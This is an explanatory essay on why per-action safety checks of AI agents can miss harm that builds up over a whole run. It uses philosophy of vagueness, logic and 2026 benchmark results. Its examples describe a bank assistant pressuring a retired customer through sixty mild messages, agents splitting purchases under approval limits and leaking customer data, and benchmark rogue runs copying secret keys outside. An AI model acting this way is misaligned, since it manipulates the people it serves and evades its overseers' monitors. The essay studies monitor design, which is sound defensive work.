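# When harmless steps add up to harm: checking single actions and whole trajectories of AI agents

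## Step checks, trajectory checks and the ways harm builds up

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a file system, an email account or a payment service. Software gives the model these tools and runs it in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Because an agent can make mistakes, or reach its goal by means nobody wanted, operators usually add a checker, which may be a second model, a set of fixed rules or a person. The checker can pass an action, block it or raise an alarm. Most checkers look at one action at a time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls on agents in regulated businesses such as insurance as almost entirely of this kind. But an agent can pass the check at every action and still do harm over the whole run.

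A *step* is one action or message by the agent together with its immediate result, such as an email and the server's confirmation, or a message and the customer's reply. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps in a run, and a *prefix* is the part of a trajectory completed so far. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) write a trajectory as $\tau = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is what the agent observed in return. In their experiments, $T$ ranged from 2 to 25.

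A *step-level check* evaluates one step, using at most that step and its immediate context. A *trajectory-level check* evaluates a whole trajectory or a prefix of it. A checker meant to stop an agent mid-run must work from a prefix because it cannot see how the run will end. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that monitors that only watch a program run and halt it can enforce a policy only if every violation already shows in some finite prefix of the run.

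The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends both step-level and trajectory-level measures. Step-level measures suit debugging and hard rules that must hold at every step, such as a ban on leaking secrets. Trajectory-level measures suit decisions about whether to release a system in a high-risk field, where the unit of harm is typically a whole episode, such as a completed workflow or a clinical recommendation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) goes further, saying that monitoring single actions "no longer suffices" for agents that work for hours or days. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of check, because a step-level checker that sees enough of the earlier steps is judging a prefix of the trajectory.

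### Sixty messages about savings

Suppose a bank's assistant sends a retired customer 60 messages to persuade her to move her savings into a product that suits her badly and that she has already turned down. In one message it asks whether she has had time to think. In another it mentions that many people her age have already switched, and in a third that the current rate ends on Friday. A checker scores each message for pressure on a scale from 0 to 1 and passes anything below 0.05. Every message scores 0.02, so they all pass. After the sixtieth, the customer moves her money, mostly because she is tired of saying no.

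A step's *harm cost* is the number a checker assigns to the harm or pressure in that step. Here the harm costs add up to $60 \times 0.02 = 1.20$, which is more than the checker could assign to any single message, however coercive. The checker only compares each harm cost with 0.05 and never computes the sum.

Suppose too that each message, read alone, is as mild as the checker scored it. The case would be far less interesting if message 31 had contained a lie.

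### Vague words and the heap

"Manipulative" and "harmful" are vague words, meaning that they have borderline cases that neither more facts nor more thought about the word can settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Similarly, sending the customer one reminder about a savings product is not manipulation and sending sixty that wear her down is, but people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether the first twenty-five were manipulative.

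Vague words also seem to follow the *tolerance principle*, the claim that a small enough change never makes a word stop applying. *Rough concepts* (2019), a paper in logic, states the principle for pairs of objects: if a predicate applies to one object, and a second object differs very little from it in the relevant respects, then the predicate applies to the second object too.

The tolerance principle looks harmless when applied once, but applying it many times produces the paradox of the heap, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If a single grain cannot make the difference between a heap and something less, then two grains do not make a heap either, nor do three, and by the same reasoning nor do a million, which is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) shows that the argument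 works equally well in reverse. If we start with a heap of a million grains and remove them one at a time, the last grain must still be a heap. A *sorites argument* (from *soros*, Greek for heap) is any argument that reaches a false conclusion by applying a tolerance principle many times.

A checker can fall into the same reasoning. If the conversation was acceptable one message ago, and the checker assumes that one more mild message cannot make it manipulative, it will approve the new message. It would then approve message 60 on the same grounds as message 2.

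The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's similar example of a dieter who does not care at all about the difference one chocolate will make to her weight. The dieter may be a better model for the savings customer than the heap of wheat. Her problem is only partly about when the word "overweight" starts to apply, because each chocolate adds some weight and the weight adds up whatever anyone calls the result.

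### Addition

Steps that each pass a check can still cause harm together, most simply when many small amounts add up to a large one. Kurady and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that needs approval for any single purchase over $100 and may not spend more than $250 a day. If the agent makes three $90 purchases in a day, none of them needs approval, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

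The daily limit in this example is an exact figure, and anyone can identify the purchase that exceeds it. A step-level check still misses the breach because it does not track the total. Vagueness therefore cannot fully explain how harmless-looking steps add up to harm. The savings case shares the purchasing agent's problem, but its limit is also vague because nobody has written down how much pressure on a customer is too much.

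A pass mark on single steps limits the total, but the limit grows with the length of the run. Sixty messages that each score just under 0.05 can bring the total close to 3.00, and six hundred close to 30.

The amounts need not be of one kind, as long as something combines them into one quantity. In another of Kurady and colleagues' cases, a loan applicant's income verification, requested amount and ratio of debt to income each clear their own limit, while the credit-risk score that they jointly feed is over the line for referral to a human. Sometimes a check on the total exists but runs too early. An insurer's rule sends any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, and passes. Then a second document adds a claim of $75,000, and no step repeats the check. (These are worked illustrations. Kurady and colleagues,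 three of whom work at a vendor, report no measurements of how often such things happen.)

Sums of money can simply be added together, but pressure on a person may not add up that way. Sixty messages in one week presumably put more pressure on someone than sixty over five years. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studies AI assistants that help one person manipulate another. Its benchmark has 1,000 five-turn conversations, in which individually plausible turns can combine into a harmful plan. Part of its safeguard is a running risk score that decays, so that older turns count for less. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, because timing, context and changes in the people involved also matter. The customer has changed between message 1 and message 50. The figure of 1.20 is therefore a crude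 summary of what happened to her, though better than none.

### Combination

Reading a confidential file and sending an email can each be a proper part of an agent's work, but an agent that reads the file and then sends an email may have leaked it. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent whose task is to summarise customer feedback and share the summary with the team. It searches the customer database, reads customers' emails containing personal details, saves the material to a working file and sends a message through an external email service. The message contains the raw customer data as well as the summary.

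The leak here comes from combining two steps, not from a quantity that builds up. An agent that reads the file a hundred times without sending anything has leaked nothing. The order of the steps also matters, unlike the order of numbers in a sum, because an agent that sends its email before opening the file has leaked nothing either.

Computer security has dealt with this pattern for decades. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids any "send" operation after a "file read". A machine with two states can enforce this rule. It starts in a state that allows every operation, and the first file read moves it permanently into a state that rejects every send. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result for systems of several agents. Two agents can reach a forbidden capability by combining their capabilities, even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example needs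 three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others.

A checker has to remember much less to catch harm by combination than harm by addition. Schneider's machine keeps a single fact about the past, and with that fact a checker can treat the email as an ordinary bad step and block it. But the rule also blocks emails that have nothing to do with the file. Dhodapkar and Pishori have the same problem when labeling their data. Their classifier can detect that an email went out after the agent touched sensitive data, but not whether the agent first removed the sensitive parts. They concede that the agent may have acted correctly in some of the runs they count as violations.

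### Drift of the standard

A checker can also go wrong by comparing each state only with the one before. Kurady and colleagues illustrate this with an insurance application that passes through several automated summaries before a human underwriter, the person who decides whether to accept the risk, reads it. The original file contains five facts that bear on the decision:

- an ambiguous business classification;
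- an unverified sprinkler certificate;
- a large earlier loss, still under investigation;
- a gap in earlier insurance cover;
- a pending lawsuit.

The first summary leaves out the certificate. The second leaves out the gap and the lawsuit, and gives the loss as $180,000 without the words "under investigation". The last keeps only the classification. At each hand-over, a check compares the new summary with the previous version and passes it. In the paper's illustrative figures, the three summaries differ from the versions before them by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, each within tolerance, but the final summary differs from the original by 0.19. The underwriter reads the final summary carefully and accepts an application that would have gone to referral on the full file.

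The remedy is an *anchored check*, which compares the present state with the starting state instead of the previous one. Applied to each message, it catches drift but not addition. If the checker in the savings case passed any message that was at most 0.02 more pressing than the last, the pressure could climb from 0.02 to 0.80 over forty messages, and the fortieth would be openly coercive. A fixed pass mark of 0.05 would have stopped the third. In the original case, the pass mark is already fixed and message 60 is exactly as mild as message 1, so holding each message to the starting standard finds nothing wrong.

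### When one step was plainly bad

In many harmful runs, the explanation is simply that one step was bad and the checker missed it. Suppose message 31 falsely tells the customer that the bank is about to close her old account, and the checker scores it only 0.02. The other fifty-nine messages hardly matter in that case, and a better step-level checker would have caught the false claim.

The annotation instructions in *StepSafe* (2026) suit runs like this one. They ask an auditor to mark the earliest action that reveals concrete intent or preparation, the earliest that "actually becomes unsafe", and the earliest that does irreversible damage or otherwise realises the harm. With the lie, message 31 is the obvious candidate for the second mark. Without it, the auditor can perhaps mark the moment of harm, when the customer moves her money, but has no good candidate for the message that became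 unsafe. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing agents whose users and tools are all benign, labels the whole trajectory safe or unsafe and lists its risky steps. The scheme provides for one risky step or several, so the sixty messages without the lie would fit it awkwardly, as an unsafe trajectory with no risky steps to list.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a step-level checker that never errs. It catches the lie in message 31 but passes all three $90 purchases and all sixty mild messages, because each meets the standard for a single step. Kurady and colleagues add the test that no single step may be the culprit. For example, an insurance account might have four irregularities, under a rule that three or more require a senior decision. One component merges two of the irregularities, which leaves three. Another then reclassifies one as immaterial, which leaves two, and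 the account escapes review. If the components ran in the opposite order, the merge would be the step that took the account below the threshold. Neither component can be singled out, because only the order decides which one does this. The test works well for addition but less well for combination, where the order is fixed because the email always comes after the file.

A trajectory-level check may catch more harmful runs than a step-level check because harm accumulated across steps, or because the step-level check missed single bad steps that it should have caught. Comparing detection rates is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

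### Four responses

A verifier can check each step against rules meant to ensure that any run made up of passing steps is acceptable. It can also judge the combined effect of the steps, either over the whole trajectory or over each prefix as the run goes on. It can enforce a *cumulative budget*, a limit set in advance on the sum of harms over a trajectory. It can also use *monotone accounting*, which keeps a record of harm that later steps can raise but never lower.

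## How the heap paradox enters a step-by-step safety proof

An operator who checks an agent step by step usually wants to draw a conclusion about the whole run. There are two ways to argue from the steps to the run. They are similar enough that the same log of passed checks can seem to support both, but they fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

### Inheritance and composition

Call the conversation with the savings customer *acceptable* as long as it is not manipulative. The *inheritance argument* concerns the conversation as it stands after each message:

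1. The conversation is acceptable before the first message.
2. If the conversation is acceptable at some point, one more mild message leaves it acceptable.
3. So the conversation is acceptable after sixty mild messages.

The *composition argument* concerns the messages, each read on its own:

1. A checker looked at each of the sixty messages independently and found it harmless.
2. So the sixty messages together are harmless.

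The inheritance argument has to go through the messages in order, because its conclusion about message 37 depends on the state left by the first 36. In the composition argument, each verdict is independent of the others, so the checker could process the sixty messages in any order or all at once.

The word "pass" is ambiguous. A log entry reading "message 37: pass" could mean that message 37 is mild, or that the conversation is still acceptable after it. The checker in the savings case scores each message alone, so a pass means only that the message is mild. Anyone who reads it as a verdict on the conversation is assuming something the checker never tested.

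### Proof by invariant

The inheritance argument has the form of a standard and perfectly good method of proof. An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and so holds throughout. Write $s_0$ for the starting state, $s \to s'$ for a permitted step from one state to the next, and $I$ for the condition. The proof needs two premises:

$$I(s_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{for all } s, s': \text{ if } I(s) \text{ and } s \to s', \text{ then } I(s').$$

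By mathematical induction, $I$ then holds after any number of steps. Call the premise on the right the *step premise*.

The method works for the purchasing agent with a daily limit of $250. The condition is that the agent has spent at most $250 today, and the controller permits a purchase only if it would keep the total within that limit. The agent starts the day having spent nothing, and no permitted purchase can break the condition. After two $90 purchases the total is $180, so the controller refuses a third. If the controller instead permitted any purchase up to $100, the step premise would be false, because a third $90 purchase would raise the total to $270. Anyone trying to prove the premise would soon find this counterexample, before the agent had spent anything.

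The savings case has invariants too, but they are too weak to show that the conversation is acceptable. For example, "no message so far has scored 0.05 or more" holds at the start, every passed message preserves it, and it is still true after message 60. The operator cares about whether the conversation is manipulative, and nobody can prove that a message scoring 0.02 keeps it from becoming so, because nobody has a definition of "manipulative" to prove it from. The step premise is plausible only because 0.02 is so small. This reasoning relies on the tolerance principle, which makes the inheritance argument a sorites argument.

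The trouble comes from combining a vague word with small but real changes in whatever the word depends on, not from the form of the argument. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, reports that when the philosopher Ruth Chang was accused of making a sorites argument, she replied that mathematical induction has the same structure and is sound, so the vagueness of the word must cause the trouble. But the steps must also change something the word depends on. "Manipulative" is vague, yet an agent that looks up the time leaves a conversation exactly as manipulative as it was before, even if it does so a million times.

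One repair is to prove that the agent meets a precise condition, strict enough that anything satisfying it clearly satisfies the vague one too. Suppose everyone agrees that a conversation with a total score of at most 0.30 is clearly acceptable. A controller that refuses any message that would take the total above 0.30 keeps the conversation within that limit, and it would have stopped the agent at message 16. The proof is then sound, and any remaining disagreement is about the choice of 0.30.

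### The first unacceptable message

Suppose that the conversation is acceptable before the first message and unacceptable after the sixtieth. Classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, then implies that one particular message took it from acceptable to unacceptable. The proof is short. Consider the numbers from 0 to 60 and pick out those after which the conversation is unacceptable. There is at least one, namely 60, and any non-empty collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. Call it $m$. It cannot be 0, so the conversation was acceptable after $m-1$ messages and unacceptable after $m$. Writing $A(k)$ for "the conversation is acceptable after $k$ messages":

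$$A(0) \text{ and not } A(60) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } m,\; A(m-1) \text{ and not } A(m).$$

The right-hand side contradicts the step premise. Anyone who accepts classical logic and the verdicts at the two ends must therefore reject the step premise, however harmless it looks. Epistemicists, who hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, accept this conclusion. *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) explains that, on their view, the step premise always has a counterexample somewhere in the series. But the proof doesn't indicate the value of $m$, so it is little help to a checker that has to decide about message 23.

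A checker that obeys the tolerance principle can never flag message $m$, because $m$ is mild and the checker passed $m-1$. Training it to spot pressure better would not help, because all sixty messages are mild and the principle requires the checker to pass every mild message.

A checker that does stop the run somewhere has to either pass or block each message, so its verdicts are sharp even if the word "manipulative" is not. It therefore blocks a first message right after passing a nearly identical one. Philosophers call it a *forced march* when somebody has to answer the same question about each case in a series, one after another. *Cut-offs and their Neighbors*, a response to the philosopher Graham Priest, agrees with him that the paradox is hard because it keeps forcing cut-off points on us that we cannot believe in. If a bank manager asks why the checker blocked message 26 and not message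 25, nothing in message 26 will explain it.

In *Vague Intensions*, Beall describes the difficulty as a clash between two claims that strongly appear true. One is full tolerance, the tolerance principle with no exceptions and so no cut-offs. The other is utility, the claim that vague words mark real distinctions and help us describe the world truly. They clash because a fully tolerant word that applies to anything in a series applies to everything in it, and so marks no distinction. The tolerant checker, for example, would pass any run of mild messages, manipulative or not, so the operator can't learn from its pass whether this run was manipulative.

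Most responses to the paradox give up full tolerance. Beall keeps it and asks what our language would then be like. He proposes that a vague word comes with a family of candidate boundaries, each a little more generous than the last, and that we build sharp "lookalikes" from this family and use them under the same name. One lookalike covers only the cases that fall inside every candidate boundary. If the strictest boundary for "acceptable" covers conversations of up to ten messages, a checker using this lookalike stops the agent at message 11. This is a lot to believe about ordinary speech, since it means "he is tall" can be true only if "tall" is secretly a sharp word. But it seems about right when a bank forbids "manipulative messaging" and an engineer turns the policy into a threshold, because the two go by the same name and only the threshold ever blocks a message.

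### Why composition fails without vagueness

The composition argument goes from a property of every part to a property of the whole. It fails because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. It doesn't depend on a tolerance principle, the premise that small changes never matter. The purchasing agent's three $90 purchases are an example, since both of the agent's limits are exact.

Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. For example, if no step of a run writes to the disk, the run doesn't either. Anyone who relies on the composition argument therefore has to show that the property they care about carries over. Harmlessness does not, because small harms can add up and harmless capabilities can combine into a dangerous one.

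An exact definition would remove the paradox from the inheritance argument but would not fix the composition argument. Suppose the bank defines manipulation as a total pressure score above 1.00. The inheritance argument's step premise is then clearly false, because message 51 raises the total from 1.00 to 1.02. The composition argument still fails because a checker that reads one message at a time does not measure the total.

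If the checker sees the whole conversation at every step, it no longer judges messages in isolation, so the operator no longer needs the composition argument. But the checker can still reason that one more mild message makes no difference, so the heap paradox still applies.

### Independent reasons for each link

A safety argument's reliance on tolerance is rarely explicit. Asgeirsson's test helps to detect it by checking whether we have independent reason to accept each link in the chain, or whether each case is supported only by the one before. In a real sorites, direct support runs out somewhere along the series, and beyond that point we accept each case only because we accepted its neighbour. If we can verify every case directly, the links follow from the facts, and rejecting tolerance doesn't block the conclusion.

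Asgeirsson applies the test to Chang's argument that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, even though neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative. The argument starts with a dreadful painter, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang improves Talentlessi in small steps until he matches Michelangelo, and assumes that no small improvement destroys comparability. The first comparison, between Talentlessi and Mozart, doesn't depend on any other. Comparisons nearer Michelangelo depend increasingly on the ones before them, so Asgeirsson concludes that the argument fails in the same way as the heap argument.

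Larry Temkin's argument about pain differs from the heap paradox because none of its comparisons depends on an earlier one for support. It starts with two years of excruciating torture and repeatedly makes the pain slightly milder and twice as long. At every stage we can compare the two experiences directly and judge the longer one to be worse. Yet a lifetime of mild discomfort seems better than the torture. One of the judgments or assumptions behind this conflict must be wrong, perhaps the assumption that "better than" is transitive.

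The same test works on the savings conversation. A reviewer reads the conversation up to a given message without seeing any earlier verdicts. After five messages, the reviewer would call it acceptable because of what those messages contain. After forty, the reviewer might well hesitate, but would probably pass it if told that it had passed after thirty-nine. In that case, the fortieth verdict would rest only on the thirty-ninth. An operator could look for this by comparing verdicts from reviewers who can see the earlier verdicts with those from reviewers who cannot, and noting where the two groups disagree.

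A proof by invariant passes the test in a different way. It shows that no permitted purchase can break the limit, without anyone having to inspect every total the purchasing agent might reach. The independent support is therefore for the link between one state and the next, rather than for the state at the end of it. Asgeirsson's own examples rely on direct inspection, but a proof must count as well, because otherwise ordinary induction would fail the test.

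The test does not settle every dispute. The philosopher Luke Elson argues that the self-torturer, who takes money for each imperceptible increase in an electric current, faces a heap paradox. Asgeirsson disagrees, arguing that each increase has its own justification.

### Valid steps and an invalid chain

All of this assumes that joining valid inferences produces a valid argument. Zardini (2008), in *Living on the Slippery Slope*, gives up that assumption and keeps tolerance. Suppose the conversation was acceptable after message 36, and that if it was acceptable then, it is acceptable after message 37. On his account, we can validly infer that it is acceptable after message 37. Each of the sixty inferences like this is valid, but the long argument that joins them is invalid. Logicians call this kind of consequence *non-transitive*, meaning that B can follow from A, and C from B, without C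 following from A.

Everyday reasoning about what is likely already works like this. In Zardini's example, if a man called Al was born in Little Italy, it is reasonable to infer that he is a native speaker of Italian. If he is a native speaker of Italian, it is reasonable to infer that he was born in Italy. But it would be absurd to infer that he was born in Italy because he was born in Little Italy. Zardini's bolder claim is that strict deduction with vague words can work the same way.

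On the usual definition, a valid argument preserves some good status, such as truth, from premises to conclusion. Zardini uses two standards. If the premises are very good, a valid argument guarantees a conclusion that is good enough, meaning good enough to assert, believe and act on. A small model shows the effect:

- The claim "the conversation is acceptable after $k$ messages" has a standing of $60-k$.
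- A claim is very good at 50 or above, and good enough at 49 or above.
- A conditional is very good if the standing drops by at most 1 from its "if" part to its "then" part.

All sixty conditionals of the form "if acceptable after $k$ messages, then acceptable after $k+1$" are very good. The claim that the conversation is acceptable after ten messages is also very good, with a standing of 50. One inference gives the claim that it is acceptable after eleven messages, which has a standing of 49 and is good enough. The next inference has the same valid form, but one of its premises is now merely good enough, so its conclusion is not guaranteed to be good enough. That conclusion, the claim about twelve messages, has a standing of 48 and meets neither standard. If the negation of a claim with standing $g$ has standing $60-g$, then "not acceptable after sixty messages" is also very good. Everything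 we wanted to believe is therefore very good, including the premise that one mild message never makes the difference, and no contradiction follows.

The model itself has a sharp line between ten messages and eleven. Zardini accepts that such a classical description may misrepresent a vague language, and he denies that any single model is the right one. But a programmer has to choose where the software puts the line.

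We can put the same idea in terms of reasons. A reviewer who has read the conversation has a direct reason to call it acceptable and may use that verdict as a premise. Someone who has only inferred the verdict may accept it but is not entitled to use it as a premise. Zardini proves that inferred reasons always support further inferences exactly when consequence is transitive (given that every claim follows from itself). An opponent who insists that inferred verdicts can always serve as premises is therefore assuming transitivity, which is the point in dispute.

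This would matter for any scheme in which each step comes with a certificate. Suppose each certificate is a guarantee that if the conversation was acceptable before a message, it is acceptable after it. Such certificates are useful only if a verifier can chain them, checking sixty short documents to draw a conclusion about the entire run. If Zardini is right, all sixty certificates can be correct and the conclusion may still not follow. Each certificate would also have to include a record of how the verifier came to accept the state before the message, either by fresh review or by inheriting acceptance from the previous step. In the model above, a fresh review after message 10 covers only message 11, so certificates based on tolerance would at best eliminate every other review.

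Zardini restricts chaining only for arguments that repeatedly apply a tolerance principle. A related system, strict-tolerant logic, also sets a lower standard for conclusions than for premises. According to *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, it agrees completely with classical logic unless the language includes a similarity relation, in which case it loses transitivity. The purchasing agent's certificates would chain to any length because they contain only arithmetic. Certificates that describe a state as "not materially different from the previous one" are the ones to worry about.

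### Objections to giving up chaining

Sixty certificates that rest on tolerance prove nothing about message 60, whether an operator accepts classical logic or Zardini's non-transitive view. A classical logician would conclude that at least one certificate is false and look for it. On the non-transitive view, the certificates cannot be chained together, so a non-transitivist would change the rule for combining them.

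Most logicians would find the change of rule very hard to accept. Mathematicians reach surprising theorems by joining obvious steps, and it is hard to see how a proof could teach anyone anything if joining steps were forbidden. Zardini replies that this objection confuses what follows from what with the rules for working it out. A non-transitive logic can have rules that each turn a correct derivation into a longer correct one. That seems a good answer, and reassuring for automated verification, because a machine could still check long derivations built with such rules.

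Zardini's answer to an objection about truth is less satisfying. The objection is that if B is true whenever A is, and C is true whenever B is, then surely C is true whenever A is, and it is hard to say what else "C follows from A" could mean. Zardini replies that the "surely" step relies on a chain of exactly the kind he rejects, and that someone who rejects chaining for vague words will also reject it for talk about the truth of vague sentences. This is consistent, but it gives no one else a reason to reject chaining.

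It is also odd to accept an argument's premises, agree that the argument is valid and still decline its conclusion. Zardini compares this to a modest historian who sincerely believes each of the 1,000 statements in his book but does not believe that all of them are true. Step checkers face a similar problem. If each of sixty certificates has a 99% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all sixty are correct is $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. This is an excellent reason to distrust long chains, but it depends on the possibility that some certificate is wrong, whereas Zardini holds that the chain can fail even when every certificate is right. He concedes that the historian's case is different, because the historian doubts the conjunction of his statements, while a believer in tolerance wants to accept all the premises of the sorites together. The comparison shows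 that it can be rational to decline a conclusion that one knows to follow, but not that the sixty messages are such a case.

The view has other defenders. Carter, in *Keeping Vague Score*, derives a non-transitive notion of entailment from an account of what it is to accept and to reject a claim, and argues that the result is plausible even before any theory. *Naive Modus Ponens and Failure of Transitivity* (2016) defends non-transitive treatments of the semantic paradoxes, such as the liar, against Zardini's objection that they give up a principle very close to *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B. Zardini does not think the objection applies to his own treatment of vagueness.

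Zardini (2019), in *Non-transitivism and the sorites paradox*, argues that someone using his logic can go through the whole forced march and give a knowledgeable verdict on every case. But that person's confidence must follow a non-standard, "super-additive" theory of probability, in which confidence that one or other of two incompatible claims is true may exceed the sum of the confidence in each. A builder of checkers would notice this drawback first. An operator who sets an alarm to go off at a 5% probability of manipulation is relying on the standard theory, and with this logic would have to work out again what the 5% means.

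## The case for checking every step

A step check can be worth having even if it proves nothing about the whole run. A checker can stop an irreversible payment or deletion in the short interval between the agent proposing it and it taking effect, whereas a check of the finished run comes too late to prevent it.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, includes a guardrail that checks each action before it runs. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task. After a block, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes a different action from the same state. A bad proposal therefore leads to one retry, whereas stopping the whole run could waste hours of good work. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues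 (2026) trained a model that also checks tool actions before they run.

A step check also identifies the action at fault. An operator told only that a sixty-message conversation was manipulative would have to reread it to find what to fix, but a step check can point to a false claim about the customer's account in message 31. Such a verdict is easy to audit because a second reviewer needs only the action, its context and the rule. The checking model in *ToolSafe* (2026) writes a brief analysis before its verdict, and judges separately whether the user's request was harmful and whether the action is linked to a third-party attack. The analysis may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but a reviewer can still compare it with the action.

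Step checks also take little computation. In the savings conversation, a checker that reads each message once does 60 message readings, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message does 1,830, unless it can reuse earlier work. For a run of 1,000 steps, the figures are 1,000 and 500,500.

### When the alarm goes off

All this assumes that the checker raises the alarm in time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures both whether and when a checker flags a violation. The first version, from January 2026, has 9,213 coding-agent runs. A revised version adds 216 runs that share no templates with the training data. Language models wrote the runs from patterns found in real security incidents, and each run has 3 to 20 steps. In a rogue run, the agent does something unauthorised during an ordinary task, such as copying secret keys to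 an outside server while migrating data. The training set pairs each of its 639 rogue runs with a clean run on the same task. Only 8.1% of the 7,935 runs in the main test set are rogue, to imitate normal use.

The January version has three measures of timing. The *early intervention rate* is the share of rogue runs that the checker flags at or before the first rogue step. The *intervention gap* is the average number of steps from the first rogue step to the alarm. *Tokens saved* is the share of the run's text that the agent doesn't produce if the alarm stops the run. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure timing. If one checker flags a twenty-step rogue run at step 4 and another flags it at step 20, both are correct, but only the first gives the operator a chance to intervene.

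In the January results, a language model judging each step had an early intervention rate of 0.59, against 0.26 for a program that looks for suspicious patterns. Their accuracy was much closer, at 63% and 56%. The revised version allows a window of three steps, and counts early alarms as a share of the rogue runs that the checker flagged at all. On the 216 new runs, half of them rogue, three language models did far better than the January figures would suggest:

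| Model used as judge | Rogue runs flagged | Share of those flagged early | Clean runs flagged | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 89% | 5.6% | $0.30 |
| o4-mini | 88% | 97% | 0.9% | $0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 93% | 5.6% | $15.00 |

Each model flagged about 85% of all the rogue runs in time. All three date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The exact figures deserve little weight. On the 1,278 paired runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge has an early intervention rate of 0.59 instead of 0.89, and it flags 36.4% of the clean runs instead of 5.6%. Both versions give 0.59, although the January definition allows no delay and the revised one allows three steps. According to the revised version, cutting the window to one step lowers the rate to 0.34, so it is hard to see how both can be right. The two versions also differ on whether the judge does better with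 the full history of the run than with the last five steps.

Felicia and colleagues tested a cascade in which the pattern-matching program decides the 74.2% of steps it is confident about and passes the rest to the language model. This cuts the cost from $0.30 to about $0.08 per 1,000 steps, but on the paired runs it also lowers the early intervention rate from 0.59 for the language model alone to 0.41. The language model's rate also fell on longer runs, from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20, and even 20 steps is short for an agent that works for hours.

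Every rogue run in StepShield contains a bad step, because the instructions to the model that wrote it specified where the agent should go wrong. The January guidelines required annotators to mark the earliest unambiguous violation and to treat ambiguous steps as benign. The sixty mild messages would have no first rogue step under these guidelines. StepShield is therefore evidence that step checks can catch single bad actions early, but it doesn't show how well they detect harm that builds up.

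### A bound on the risk of each action

A checker that estimates the probability of harm can rely on a wrong theory of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that allows for this. The guardrail weights many theories of the world by how well they fit the evidence so far, and discards the implausible ones. It then calculates the probability that the proposed action causes harm under each remaining theory, and rejects the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold $C$.

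A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines which theories stay. A theory stays if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old folder, and the guardrail has three theories about whether anyone still needs it:

| Weight of the theory | Probability that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1% |
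| 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 40% |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the theory with weight 0.1 drops out because its weight is below the required 0.2. The highest remaining estimate is 2%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% allows the deletion. With $\alpha = 0.05$, all three theories stay, the highest estimate is 40%, and the guardrail rejects the deletion. A guardrail that took the weighted average of the three estimates would get about 4.7% and allow it.

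Now let $h_\tau(t, x)$ be the probability of harm at step $t$ according to theory $\tau$, given everything observed so far and a context $x$ that includes the proposed action. Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $S_t$ for the set of theories that stay at step $t$. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the weight that the true theory had at the start, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every step and in every context:

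$$h_{\tau^*}(t, x) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S_t} h_\tau(t, x).$$

The guarantee "at every step" applies to the risk of each action, not to the total risk over the run. The number $\delta$ limits the chance that the guardrail's estimate is ever too low, and this chance does not grow with the length of the run. But the estimate itself concerns harm at one step, so a guardrail with $C = 0.1$ can allow action after action that each carry a 10% chance of harm while the inequality holds throughout. According to a footnote in the paper, if every action in a run of 25 has a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of harm somewhere in the run is about 0.93.

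The paper's experiment shows the same effect. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent chooses among ten options, and a reward above a certain size causes an explosion that ends the episode. One guardrail "cheats" by using the true probability of an explosion. It prevents nearly all explosions when its threshold is low, but they are common at a threshold of $C = 0.1$. Better estimates could not fix this, because the guardrail's estimates are already perfect.

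The guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that the true theory is among the candidates from the start and that the guardrail can compute the weights. If the true theory began with a weight of 0.1 and the operator wants $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005, so the guardrail has to consider even very doubtful theories. In the experiment, guardrails with $\alpha$ near zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion and earned little. The paper lists excessive caution among its open problems, as well as the difficulty of computing the weights and the possibility that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

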